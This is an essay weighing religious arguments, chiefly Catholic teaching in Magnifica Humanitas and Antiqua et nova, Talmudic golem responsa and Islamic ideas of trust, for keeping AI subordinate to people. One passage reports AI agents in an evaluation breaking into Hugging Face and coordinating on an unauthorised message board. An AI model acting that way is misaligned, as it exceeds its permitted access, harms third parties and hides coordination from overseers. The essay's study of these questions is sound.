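# Religious arguments for keeping AI under human control, and what religious leaders mean by replacement

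## Who speaks for religions on AI, and what they ask for

Pope Leo XIV writes in paragraph 97 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 letter on artificial intelligence (AI), that human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", must always guide technical innovation and set its limits. This expresses the idea of human primacy, which holds that human beings, not machines, should set the ends of technology and answer for its use. Other Christians, as well as Jews, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, have argued for versions of this idea, on different grounds and with very unequal authority to bind believers.

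These leaders mostly use "AI" to mean what engineers mean by it. The Vatican's earlier document on the subject, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), starts from the definition that computer scientist John McCarthy used for his 1956 Dartmouth workshop: making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. It then distinguishes "narrow" systems, which translate, classify images or answer questions, from the general intelligence that many researchers hope to build.

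### Kinds of statement, and whom they bind

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches on faith, morals or social questions. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, asked Catholics to give a pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", which is less than the assent they owe to a defined dogma. Theologians commonly distinguish between the moral principles in an encyclical and its judgements about circumstances, on which a faithful Catholic has more room to disagree. For example, it is a principle that AI must serve people, while claims about how fast AI is advancing or which law would restrain it are judgements about circumstances.

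Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, issued the doctrinal note *Antiqua et nova* with the approval of Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor. Its authority is harder to state than an encyclical's. According to *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the text, notes from the doctrinal department have often corrected errors or reaffirmed truths that the surrounding culture had put in doubt, but this one has a different purpose. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, reads it as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI over several years, brought together in one text. That makes the note more useful as a collection of those statements than as a ruling. The departments wrote it mainly for those who hand on the faith (parents, teachers, pastors and bishops), and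 also for anyone who agrees that technology should serve the human person.

Protestantism has no central authority. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, states its positions in resolutions. Delegates from its churches, called messengers, vote on these at the annual meeting. A resolution records the view of that year's messengers and cannot bind local congregations, because they govern themselves. The Orthodox churches also govern themselves, but as whole churches rather than as individual congregations. The Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople ranks first in honour among their heads but cannot legislate for the other churches.

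In Islam, religious guidance usually takes the form of a fatwa, a qualified jurist's opinion on a question of religious law. Unlike a court judgment, it does not compel anyone, and a believer who finds it unpersuasive may go to another scholar. Sunni Muslims have no higher office to settle disagreements between scholars, although councils of jurists issue joint opinions and some states appoint an official mufti. Most Twelver Shia Muslims choose a senior jurist to follow, and his opinions are binding on them. A rabbinic responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a question about Jewish law, works in a similar way to a fatwa. It has force for the person who asked and for communities that accept that rabbi's authority. Other rabbis may build on it or reject it, and no body has authority over all of Judaism to decide who was right.

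Buddhism and Hinduism have no central authority either. The head of a monastery or a guru may speak for an order or a lineage, but often for nobody else. No one can issue an encyclical on AI for all Hindus, so the lack of one is very weak evidence of what Hindus think.

A leader's own speech binds nobody, however senior the speaker. Sarah Mullally, in *Archbishop of Canterbury’s House of Lords debate on the human impact* (2026), spoke as the Church of England's senior bishop and as a member of the upper chamber of the British Parliament. Her motion, as the House of Lords Library (2026) printed it beforehand, was only that the House "takes note" of AI's impact on human relationships and society, wording that lets members debate without deciding anything. Church Times' *Leader comment* (2026) still called the speech widely reported and warmly received, and attributed some of that to timing,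 since the encyclical had come out less than two weeks before.

### From the Rome Call to the House of Lords

| Date | Statement | Kind | Main point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | Voluntary pledge, binding only on those who sign | Signatories commit themselves to shared ethical principles |
| June 2023 | Southern Baptist Convention on AI | Denominational resolution | Human dignity should be central to any rules for AI |
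| 14 June 2024 | Pope Francis at the G7 summit in Italy | Leader's speech | Decisions should stay with people |
| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et nova* | Doctrinal note | AI is a product of human intelligence |
| 25 May 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Encyclical | Human intelligence must guide innovation and limit it |
| 5 June 2026 | Mullally in the House of Lords | Leader's speech | AI should serve humanity and not diminish it |

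Every entry here began with a church or a church leader. Most are Catholic, partly because the Vatican has offices whose job is to issue dated, numbered documents. A tradition that reasons through thousands of answers to individual questioners doesn't produce such a series of documents, so a chronology will always make it seem to have said less than it has.

The two Vatican texts differ in structure as well as rank. *Antiqua et nova* has 117 paragraphs. It first compares what "intelligence" means in machines and in people, then sets out a Christian account of human intelligence before turning to ethics and to particular fields such as relationships and work. The Vatican published it on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose work partly underlies its account of the intellect.

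Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, ten days before publication. According to the Vatican's press bulletin, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), that day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labour. *Rerum Novarum* began Catholic social doctrine, the Church's teaching on society, work and politics. By choosing its anniversary, Leo XIV put AI in the same class as the factory system, as something that changes how people live together.

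The new encyclical has an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion, with 245 numbered points, according to LaPresse's news agency report *Risk of new forms of dehumanisation, we must urgently remain human* (2026). In the outline in the Vatican's *The Encyclical Letter*, the first chapter concerns a "dynamic approach" faithful to the Gospel and the second covers the principles of social doctrine. AI first enters the chapter titles with the third, "Technology and Dominance". Leo's requests on AI therefore apply principles that predate computers. Popes have usually left the launch of an encyclical to cardinals, but Leo presented this one in person, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the speakers.

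### Three things "subordinate" can mean

Christian Today's *Archbishop of Canterbury highlights benefits and risks of AI* reported that Mullally had joined Leo in calling for AI to be "the servant of humanity rather than its replacement". This fairly summarizes the tone of both leaders, but "servant" and "replacement" each cover several demands, and a person could accept some of them and reject others.

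Calling AI a servant places it below people, which can mean three things. The first is service, meaning that the system works for purposes people have chosen, as a translation app does when a traveller wants to order dinner. The second is that the system has no authority over people. A writer, for example, can ignore a word that a spell-checker underlines. The third is correctability, meaning that people can change what the system does or stop it, as they can turn down a thermostat.

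Household machines tend to be subordinate in all three senses, which may be why one word has seemed enough, but it is easy to find cases where only one sense applies.

- *Service only.* A benefits office runs a program that decides claims. Parliament chose its purpose, and it pays most claimants what the law grants them. Claimants must accept its decisions, however, and no official has the means to alter one or shut the program down.
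- *No authority only.* A computer worm goes on spreading years after its author lost interest. Nobody has to obey it. It serves no one's purpose any longer, and nobody has managed to stop it.
- *Correctability only.* After a fault in its settings, a shop's rota program assigns shifts that suit neither the owner nor the staff. The staff must still work those shifts. The owner could switch the program off at any moment.

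Once the senses are distinguished, paragraph 97 looks less complete than it first seems. Guiding innovation means choosing its purposes, and setting limits implies some power to halt it. But innovation is the making of technology, so someone could accept the sentence, let people guide the design and fix the limits, and then give the finished machine authority over a workforce or a court list. Ruling that out requires a further argument about what people may hand over.

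In 2025 the Vatican departments had come closer to addressing the control of AI systems in operation. They ask that human intelligence direct AI, but concede that as models learn more independently, the ability to keep control of them so that they serve human purposes "may effectively diminish". Control appears in that passage as a means to an end. People need to be able to correct a system to be sure that it still serves them.

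### The secular vocabulary, and what agents can do

Researchers who study AI risk on non-religious grounds have their own terms for some of these ideas. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment aims at service, while loss of control is a severe failure of correctability. A well-aligned system could in principle still be impossible to stop.

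These terms have gained practical importance with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR does not consider its present tests reliable beyond that length. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board.

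According to OpenAI's incident report, the company traced the attack to its agents about a week after it ended and moved to contain them. Because people could still contain the agents, the episode was not a full loss of control, but it means the Vatican departments' worry about diminishing control is no longer conjecture. Their description of current AI as mostly "narrow" systems with specific and limited functions is badly out of date after less than two years.

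### Three things "replacement" can mean

A self-service till replaces a cashier in a task and, once a shop has installed enough of them, in a job. Economists use "replace" in this sense, and so does Mullally when she brings up how many young people in Britain are not in work or education.

A machine can also take a person's place in a relationship or an office. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement instead of ringing a friend has given the chatbot a friend's role. An office is a role that a community entrusts to a particular person, such as judge or priest, and a machine could come to hold one too. The Vatican departments warn that people who exchange relationships with God and with others for interactions with technology risk replacing real relationships with a "lifeless image". How common this is remains unclear. The House of Lords Library found that companionship was the least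 common use of AI in the United Kingdom in 2025 and the most common in the United States, and it described the evidence on how such use affects human relationships as limited.

In its broadest sense, replacement means a successor to humanity. The everyday version is the claim that machines are the next step in evolution. This claim is common in science fiction, and some people now make it in earnest. The Vatican departments note that some people fear superintelligence could eclipse the human person, while others would welcome the change.

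A machine can therefore be a servant and still replace someone. A self-service till serves the shopkeeper's purposes, has no authority over the customers and stops when someone unplugs it, but the cashier has still lost her job. Anyone who objects to that needs a reason other than the danger of machines escaping human control.

Reports of these speeches can shift from one sense of "replacement" to another. Church Times reported that Mullally had argued that human beings risked being "eroded, devalued, and replaced" by AI, which sounds like a warning about the end of the species. In the text her office published, Mullally attributes the worry to others, who think "the things which make us unique as humans" are at risk. The cause she gives is people turning to chatbots for comfort or wisdom when they are lonely or grieving, which is replacement in a relationship.

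Predicting that machines will not replace people also differs from holding that they must not. LaPresse quotes Leo as writing that no machine "will ever be able to replace" humanity in its splendour. Mullally quotes him, from the same encyclical, as writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". The second statement can seem unnecessary if the first is true, but the two are consistent if they refer to different kinds of replacement. Splendour is a matter of human worth, which a machine does not acquire by doing a person's work, but employers, families and governments can still put machines where people used to be. Mullally combines the prediction and the moral claim when she tells the Lords that she does not believe a robot "will or should" replace human beings at some bedsides. Hospitals may yet prove her wrong about "will", but she could still defend "should" if she can say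 what a patient is owed that a machine cannot give.

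## The claim that humans have a standing machines cannot share

Mullally's "should" depends on people having a claim on one another that no machine has. Jews and Christians usually derive such a claim from Genesis 1:27, in which God creates human beings in his own image. The verse doesn't explain what the image is, and only a few other passages in the Hebrew Bible mention it, so theologians have disagreed about what it means. This matters for AI because a machine could come to share some of the things they have identified with the image, but perhaps not others.

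### Three readings of the image of God

Noreen Herzfeld sorted the interpretations into three groups in *Creating in Our Own Image* and her book *In Our Image*, both published in 2002. Herzfeld, a professor of computer science with a doctorate in theology, noticed that AI researchers had split in much the same way over what a machine would need to resemble a person.

The oldest reading treats the image as a capacity that each person has, usually reason. Greek philosophers had thought reason the most godlike human faculty, and most Christian writers before the Reformation tied the image to it in some way. Herzfeld pairs this reading with symbolic AI, an early research programme whose followers held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, so that anything able to store and rearrange symbols could in principle think. Symbolic programs soon played chess, but they could not do what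 a two-year-old does, such as recognise a face or follow a simple story. Machines built on other principles have since learned to do both. Theo-Puzzles, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022), listed recognising faces and summarising texts among the skills that people had once taken as signs of human reason and that programmers had now given to machines. (*Imago Dei* is Latin for "image of God".)

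Other theologians understand the image of God as a task given to humans. The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad compared it to the statues that ancient kings put up in provinces they did not visit. A statue showed whose land it was, and von Rad saw human beings as God's deputies on earth, charged with looking after it. The AI counterpart is a program that people judge purely by its results. One example is IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess moves a second and was not designed to copy how a human player thinks.

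Herzfeld traces the fear of replacement to this reading. If being human means getting things done, she argues, then people are right to fear a machine that does them better. She answers with the example of a 93-year-old friend who can do very little and is no less in the image of God. The example counts against anyone who measures the image by output. It has less force against von Rad, for whom humans are like a statue that represents a king because he put it there. A better-carved statue by somebody else would not take over that role, and a machine that managed a forest better than any forester would still not have received the commission. Dennis Weiss, in a review also titled *In Our Image*, quotes the demand that Herzfeld's book draws from the task reading: if dominion over nature is part of the image, "we must ensure that we remain in control" of it. Neither of the other readings leads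 so directly to human control of AI.

Herzfeld prefers the view of Karl Barth, a twentieth-century Swiss Protestant theologian, who located the image of God in relationship, first between people and God and then among people. He meant the relationship itself, not the ability to form one, so nobody has the image alone. Herzfeld treats the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, as the counterpart to this view in AI. Weiss reasonably objects that a test can use conversation to detect intelligence without implying that intelligence consists of conversation.

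Herzfeld reported in 2002 that no computer had come close to passing the test. By 2025 the Vatican departments warned, in paragraph 59 of *Antiqua et nova*, that people can no longer assume they will know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Barth asked for much more than passing as human. He held that in a full encounter each party is open to being known by the other, the two speak and truly hear each other, they help each other, and they do so gladly, without coercion. Herzfeld thinks a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to meet these conditions. She leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine, although she argues in the book that computers lack what is "of God" in each person, the common ground on which people meet. Her later book, *The Artifice of Intelligence*, extends Barth's account to AI.

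Weiss points out that Herzfeld begins her book with the image as what makes humans unique, but accepts in the last chapter that a relational reading implies no essential difference between humans and other creatures. If so, the relational reading does little to support a special standing for humans, though it gives them a strong reason to protect their relationships. Marius Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that theologians had shifted their readings of the image from capacities to tasks and relationships because evolutionary and cognitive science made human abilities look less distinctive. He warns that human-level AI could put the newer readings in serious doubt too.

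### What the Vatican departments mean by intelligence

*Antiqua et nova* draws on all three readings. The departments first object to how AI researchers use the word "intelligence". In paragraphs 10 and 11 they say that researchers use it functionally, calling a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it arrives at them. The departments say that in human beings, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. They conclude in paragraph 12 that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think".

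*Antiqua et Nova* begins its account of human intelligence with Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two ways in which a single intelligence works (paragraph 14). *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, as when someone sees that a whole is greater than its part. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step, as in long division. Paragraph 15 extends "rational" to include willing, loving, choosing and desiring, and the bodily functions related to them.

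This intelligence is embodied, because body and soul form one nature and the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body (16–17). It is relational, because people learn with and through others, and because God, whom Christians believe to be three persons in one, made them for communion (18–20). It is also open to truth, by which the departments mean that people want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer has no practical use, and ultimately want to seek God (21–23). Their examples include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, a friend who knows the right word to say, and people who learn from an illness or a sunset (27, 33).

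The departments argue in paragraphs 30 to 33 that AI falls short of this because it works by computation on data and has neither a body nor a personal history. In paragraph 32 they write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which allows that it might one day. But in paragraph 61 they write that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, since emotions involve the whole person, body included, which sounds like a permanent limit. Robots, however, have bodies of a sort, with cameras and touch sensors. The departments would presumably answer that a metal frame is not living flesh, and then the argument would depend more on being alive than on having a body.

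Paragraph 35 contains the note's best-known claim, that people should see AI as a product of human intelligence and not as an artificial form of it. The contrast alone doesn't prove much, because a thing can be both. A pocket calculator is a product of human arithmetic and still does arithmetic. The claim depends on the broad definition of intelligence in paragraph 10. If intelligence means a faculty of a whole living person, no program has it, however well it performs. Someone who uses the word in the narrower, functional sense can accept this and still expect machines to outdo people at most intellectual work. The departments do not deny that, and they say in paragraph 9 that AI can already "augment or even supersede" human abilities in many fields.

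Paragraph 34 matters more to the claim about human standing than any comparison of abilities. In it, the departments warn that treating human and machine intelligence as close equivalents encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. They write that a person's worth rests on a dignity that comes from being created in God's image, and that this dignity remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. If an unconscious patient keeps her full dignity while she can do nothing, then a machine's lack of some ability can't be the reason it has no such dignity. The preceding paragraphs are therefore less important than their length suggests.

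### What Leo XIV concedes and what he denies

In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo admits that nobody fully understands AI systems. In paragraph 99 he still says flatly that they "do not undergo experiences" and "do not feel joy or pain". He says they have no moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. They may simulate empathy and understanding, he writes, "but they do not understand what they produce". The economist Michael Strain (2026), in *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*, calls this passage the most provocative part of the encyclical.

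A person can know that a thing lacks some property without knowing how the thing works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, yet they were sure the tablets felt nothing because of a general belief about which kinds of thing have feelings. Leo may be reasoning in the same way. If only living beings with souls can have experiences, a model has none, whether or not engineers can explain what happens inside it. Paragraphs 98 and 99 are then consistent, but paragraph 99 becomes a conclusion from Christian teaching about the human person, and readers who reject that teaching have little reason to accept the conclusion. If Leo meant paragraph 99 as a factual report about the software, paragraph 98 would undermine it, because he says there that nobody fully understands these systems.

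The answer also varies with what Leo is denying. Whether a model understands depends largely on the definition. A model that explains a clause in a lease and applies it correctly to a new case understands the clause by the standard an examiner would use for a law student. Whether it can bear responsibility depends partly on what other people would accept as answering for harm. Experience is the hardest of the three to settle because researchers have no agreed test for it, yet Leo denies it as firmly as the other two.

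Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the encyclical's launch, said that his team had found "evidence of introspection" in AI models. He also described internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and said that he did not know what this meant. The word "functionally" is important because a state can play the part of fear, for instance by making a model more cautious, without any feeling. Olah's claim is therefore compatible with Leo's denial, though it suggests that the question is open. Given the usual distinction between principles and judgements about circumstances, a Catholic could arguably hold that human dignity is a matter of principle and still think that a pope might be mistaken about the inner life of present-day models.

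### An artificial man in the Talmud

Rabbis discussed the standing of an artificial person long before computers. In a story from the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), included in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," he says. "Return to your dust!" Later Jews called such a being a golem.

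Zvi Ashkenazi, a leading European rabbi, asked whether a golem would count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jewish law requires for certain prayers. People said that his ancestor Elijah, a rabbi in Chelm, had made such an artificial man. Ashkenazi's collected responsa first appeared in Amsterdam in 1712, according to The Jewish Press' *A Three-Century Old First Edition*.

In *Chakham Tzvi* 93, Ashkenazi begins with arguments for and against counting a golem among the children of Israel. Leviticus 22:32 speaks of God being sanctified "within the children of Israel", which might exclude a golem. But the Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. It also counts five sons as those of Michal, King Saul's daughter, because she raised them, though her sister bore them. If raising a child can make someone its parent, perhaps the handiwork of righteous men also counts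 as their offspring, and a golem made by a sage belongs to Israel.

Ashkenazi decides that a golem cannot count as the tenth man for prayers, because Zeira destroyed one. Genesis 9:6 forbids shedding the blood of "a human, by a human", and the Hebrew can also mean a human *within* a human. Ashkenazi takes the verse to protect only someone who formed in a mother's womb, so Zeira did not commit murder. But Ashkenazi reasons that Zeira would not have destroyed something useful, and a golem that could count as the tenth man would have been useful.

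Ashkenazi denies the golem the protection of the law against murder because of where it came from, and he leaves it out of the quorum because of what he infers from Zeira's behaviour. A writer in the Jewish journal Sapir (2023) takes him to believe that a golem cannot replicate some aspect of humanity, but his responsum doesn't mention any missing ability. Other commentators have relied on the golem's silence, since Jewish tradition often defines a human being as one who speaks. A chatbot would meet that definition but would still fail Ashkenazi's test of origin.

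Read strictly, Ashkenazi's test would also exclude a child who had developed in an artificial womb, a result few people would accept. Some rabbis have looked for other grounds. *Minimal Prayer-Life*, from Sefaria, an online library of Jewish sources, reproduces a text in which a later commentator argues that a golem has no soul that could receive reward or punishment in the world to come, and so has no duty to keep the commandments. Someone without that duty cannot count towards the quorum. Yet the commentator wonders whether a golem that could eat might count towards the ten for grace after meals, as a child can.

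The most sympathetic reading comes from a Rabbi Zadok, whose view J. David Bleich described in a 1998 article on cloning that Sefaria excerpts. Zadok supposed that Rava made the man for some purpose the Talmud does not disclose, and that Zeira destroyed him because he feared the man would keep growing and cause havoc. If that was Zeira's reason, the story is not evidence that an artificial man is not human.

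A contributor to Jewish Vues complains that much Jewish discussion of AI never goes beyond the golem, and concedes that the comparison can seem strained, since a golem is a body made by mystical means and AI is code. The rabbis' disagreement is still useful because they separated questions that Christian writers on AI often treat as one. They could give different answers to whether a made thing can do what people do, whether it is a person, and whether someone may destroy it.

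### From difference to subordination

The Christian version of the argument can be set out in six steps.

1. God made human beings in his image.
2. Whoever bears that image has a dignity that does not depend on ability.
3. Machines do not bear the image.
4. Human beings therefore have a standing that machines do not share.
5. Only a being with that standing may decide for people.
6. No machine, therefore, may have authority over people.

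Steps 1 to 4 show that AI is different from us, but not that it must be subordinate, because people often let things without dignity settle matters for them. Drivers stop at red lights, and in Acts 1:26 the apostles draw lots to choose who will take Judas's place in one of the highest offices of the early Church.

A defender would say that a traffic light has no authority of its own, since drivers are obeying the council that installed it, and that the apostles believed God was choosing through the lot. This is a good answer, but it turns step 5 into a premise about where authority comes from, and that premise allows a machine to decide as long as someone with the right standing has put it in charge. A parliament that voted to let an AI system allocate hospital beds could defend itself in the same way. To rule that out, the defender has to show that some decisions should not be handed over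 at all, perhaps because they require a conscience.

Even a sound argument for step 6 would establish only one of the three kinds of subordination. The claim that AI should serve human purposes needs a different premise, for instance that a thing with no interests of its own is there to be used. The claim that people must be able to correct or stop AI follows more naturally from their having to answer for what it does. Shared standing doesn't settle who is in charge either. A six-year-old bears the image of God as fully as her parents do, but they still have authority over her.

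### Ability or status

One can leave God out of the first three steps and argue instead that people can reason, judge and love, and machines can't. This version appeals to people whatever their religion, and they can check whether it is true. But it may turn out to be false, and researchers keep building machines that do things on the list. Someone who based human standing on the ability to summarise a text would have had to give up that basis by 2022, and choosing another ability would only postpone the problem.

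A worse difficulty is that the ability version supports human control only while humans are the most able. If a machine became more able, it would, by the same reasoning, have the better claim to decide.

The version that relies on a status given by God avoids both problems. The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* (2026) asks whether intelligence can ever confer the dignity that Christians regard as intrinsic to the human person. On the status version it cannot, and no test result could give a machine that status or take it away from a person. Progress in AI doesn't undermine Ashkenazi's rule either, because a golem has no mother, however capable it becomes.

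The argument has a gap, which Alan Turing noticed in his 1950 paper proposing the Turing test. He imagined a critic who says that God has given souls to people but not to machines, and replied that this seems to restrict God's power, because God could give a machine a soul if he saw fit. A believer can answer that Genesis records such a gift only to human beings. That is a reason not to treat machines as image-bearers now, but it doesn't show that they never could be, so step 3 is a claim only about what God has done.

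Both Vatican texts combine an argument from human status with claims about what machines can't do. Paragraph 34 of *Antiqua et nova* rests on status, while the paragraphs just before it and paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas* describe machines' limits. The case for human dignity would still hold if those descriptions proved wrong, but readers who took them as the main argument might conclude that the Church's case had failed if a new model surprised them.

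### Could a machine have experiences?

One objection is that nobody can rule out experience in a machine, and that a machine with experiences might have a claim on us. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel, a founder of the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, rejects the first point. In a paper he gave on 16 October 2026 at a webinar of the Evangelical Fellowship of India, he argued that AI is an information-processing machine and so cannot become conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026). This assumes that processing information can never amount to consciousness. Many neuroscientists describe the brain as an information processor, and some philosophers think consciousness is nothing more than the right kind of processing. Samuel can reject their view, as most Christians who believe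 in a soul would, but his argument then depends on the soul rather than on any fact about computers.

Samuel also compared reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules with human disobedience in the Bible. The comparison can't hold literally if he is right that machines lack consciousness. A machine without awareness can at most malfunction, because it can't knowingly choose to disobey as Adam and Eve did.

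Strain is more cautious. He doubts that AI will ever have an inner life, and puts the burden of proof on those who believe it has one. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe in the meantime, but it supports only the claim that nobody has shown that machines feel, not Leo's claim that they do not. It also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. People who wrongly credit machines with feelings may waste sympathy and money on them, and perhaps refuse to switch off something dangerous, while those who wrongly deny the feelings may cause suffering in a very large number of copies.

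The best reply is that human standing does not depend on whether machines can feel. Christians already accept that a being can feel without bearing the image of God, because most of them think this of animals. Paragraph 2418 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church says that it is contrary to human dignity to make animals suffer needlessly, and that people should not give animals the love they owe only to persons. A machine that felt pain could similarly have moral status, meaning that its interests counted, without having human dignity. This reply protects the argument for human standing, but it does not justify indifference to what machines might feel.

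### Does the argument persuade only believers?

Premise 1 is a statement about God, and someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept it. Catholic writers usually reply that non-believers already accept its consequences. In paragraph 34 the Vatican departments say that the dignity they describe underpins the tradition of human rights, which they call a point of convergence in the search for common ground. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the common observation that modern humanism is often a secular form of the doctrine of the image of God. If so, many atheists already hold something like premise 2. They believe that a person in a coma has the same rights as a professor, despite the difference in their mental abilities.

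This reply supports human dignity better than it supports excluding machines. A secular person can believe that all humans have equal rights without having a view about what else might have rights. A believer can say that God drew the line around humanity, but a non-believer who draws it there needs another reason. If she cites human abilities, she returns to the version of the claim that AI can undermine, and if she cites membership of the species, critics will ask why biology should matter morally.

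An argument can be sound without convincing everyone, and believers are free to live and vote by it. But if they want a law on AI that binds people of every religion and none, they need to supplement the argument from human status with others. Arguments about who will answer for a machine's mistakes are likely to persuade more people than appeals to Genesis.

### If a machine did have moral status

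If researchers became confident that some AI system could suffer or had interests of its own, its duty to serve would be the hardest claim to defend. People may use a hammer purely for their own ends because it has no ends of its own, but that would no longer be true of the AI system. In *AI*, a Catholic column, Elizabeth Scalia mentions a rabbi who remarked, at a meeting between religious scholars and Anthropic, that a conscious AI would be enslaved. Scalia finds the thought troubling but denies that AI could ever be conscious. If she were wrong, the rabbi's remark would need an answer, and it would probably not be enough to say that the system had been designed to enjoy its work.

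Barth required that help be given gladly and without coercion, and a system engineered to be unable to refuse would not meet that condition. *Our robots, ourselves*, Mark Edwards's (2002) review of Herzfeld's book, begins with David, the robot boy in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, who has no choice but to love whoever activates him. The more firmly people ensured that a machine would serve them, the less it could be the companion that Herzfeld thinks AI researchers are looking for.

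Even if machines had moral status, the case for banning them from authority over people would hardly be affected. Moral status entitles a being to consideration but doesn't give it a right to rule. Horses and foreign tourists both have interests, but neither can vote in a British election. A system would need some other basis for authority over people, such as their consent.

If machines could share this standing, correcting them or shutting them down would need more justification than it does now, because it might harm them. It could still be justified in some cases. States quarantine people with dangerous infections, although those people have full human dignity and have done nothing wrong. Zadok's reading of the golem story is similar, since Zeira destroyed what may have been a human being because he feared what it would do as it grew. Anyone defending a shutdown on these grounds would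 have to show, for each system, that the danger was real and that no gentler measure would work.

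## Stewardship and idolatry: the claim that what people make must not rule them

Jews, Christians and Muslims have a possible reason to keep authority with people, which is that if God lent human beings their authority over the world, it isn't entirely theirs to give away. Human dignity alone is not a sufficient argument against a parliament putting a machine in charge of people, because anyone who has authority can usually pass some of it on.

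### Authority on loan

In Genesis 1:28 God tells the first human beings to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over its animals. Biblical writers use the Hebrew verbs for "subdue" and "rule" elsewhere for conquest and for the rule of kings. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in a garden to "till" and "keep" it, with verbs that can also mean to serve and to guard. Believers who speak of stewardship read the two verses together to mean that people have real power over the world but are looking after it for God, who owns it. The Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* treats science and technology as part of this calling in paragraphs 24 and 25.

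Suppose a woman minds a neighbour's farm for a year. She may drive his tractor, buy a milking machine and set it to start at five each morning. But the farm isn't hers, so she may not sign it over to the machine's manufacturer or promise to follow every recommendation from its software, even if those recommendations draw on more knowledge of cows than she has.

The stewardship argument holds that God owns the world and lends people authority over it. They make tools to do the work he gave them, using materials and talents that also came from him. On this view, a person who starts taking orders from a tool gives away authority that God only lent them.

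The legal maxim that a delegate may not delegate has exceptions, and the Bible also allows some delegation. In Exodus 18 Moses is exhausted from hearing disputes all day, so he takes his father-in-law's advice and appoints judges for the easier cases. Since stewardship can't forbid all delegation, the argument needs the further premise that only someone who can answer to the owner may hold part of the trust. Moses's judges could answer in this way, but most Christians would say that a machine can't. In paragraph 46 the Vatican departments accept that people hand tasks and even choices to AI, but they hold the users "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated".

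With that premise, the argument covers more than the appeal to human dignity did. It gives a reason for all three kinds of subordination. A tool should serve the purposes of the trust, it should not give the trustee orders, and the trustee must be able to stop it, since a farmer who can't switch off a milking machine can't look after the cows. The argument also covers harm to things other than people, so an automated fishing fleet that emptied a sea would violate the trust even if it never governed anyone.

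In November 2026, Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, called AI a faint reflection of human intelligence, which God created, and said "it's ours to guide and correct", according to WPXI's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). A steward would have to take "ours" to mean "in our care", because a steward, unlike an owner, is not free to neglect the property.

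### Khalifa and amana

In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth. English translators often write "vicegerent", an old word for a ruler's deputy. The angels ask why he would put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. God answers that he knows what they do not, and teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels cannot recite. In 33:72, God offers the *amana*, or trust, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, and they refuse it out of fear. The human being accepts it, and the verse describes him as unjust and ignorant.

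Classical commentators commonly took the trust to mean the duties that God imposes, with reward for keeping them and punishment for neglecting them. On that reading, only a being that can obey or disobey can hold the trust. A Muslim could argue that a machine, like the mountains, cannot take on a duty, however powerful it is. Another verse, 4:58, commands people to return trusts to those entitled to them and to judge justly. An official who let a program decide his cases would arguably break such a trust, even if the program decided most of them well.

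*Khalifa* is a weaker basis for the argument than *amana*. The word comes from a root that means to come after, and some early commentators took it to mean that humans succeeded earlier inhabitants of the earth, or that each generation succeeds the last. Ibn Taymiyya, a jurist who died in 1328, objected to calling anyone God's deputy, because a deputy stands in for someone absent and God is never absent. Modern writers did much to popularize the belief that all humanity is God's deputy. A Muslim who rejects that belief can still argue from *amana*, the trust.

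In the story of the names, God announces Adam's appointment before he teaches Adam anything. Adam's knowledge equips him for the role, but he did not earn the role by knowing more than the angels, as the story may seem to suggest. An AI system that knew more than Adam would therefore have no claim to the role on that basis.

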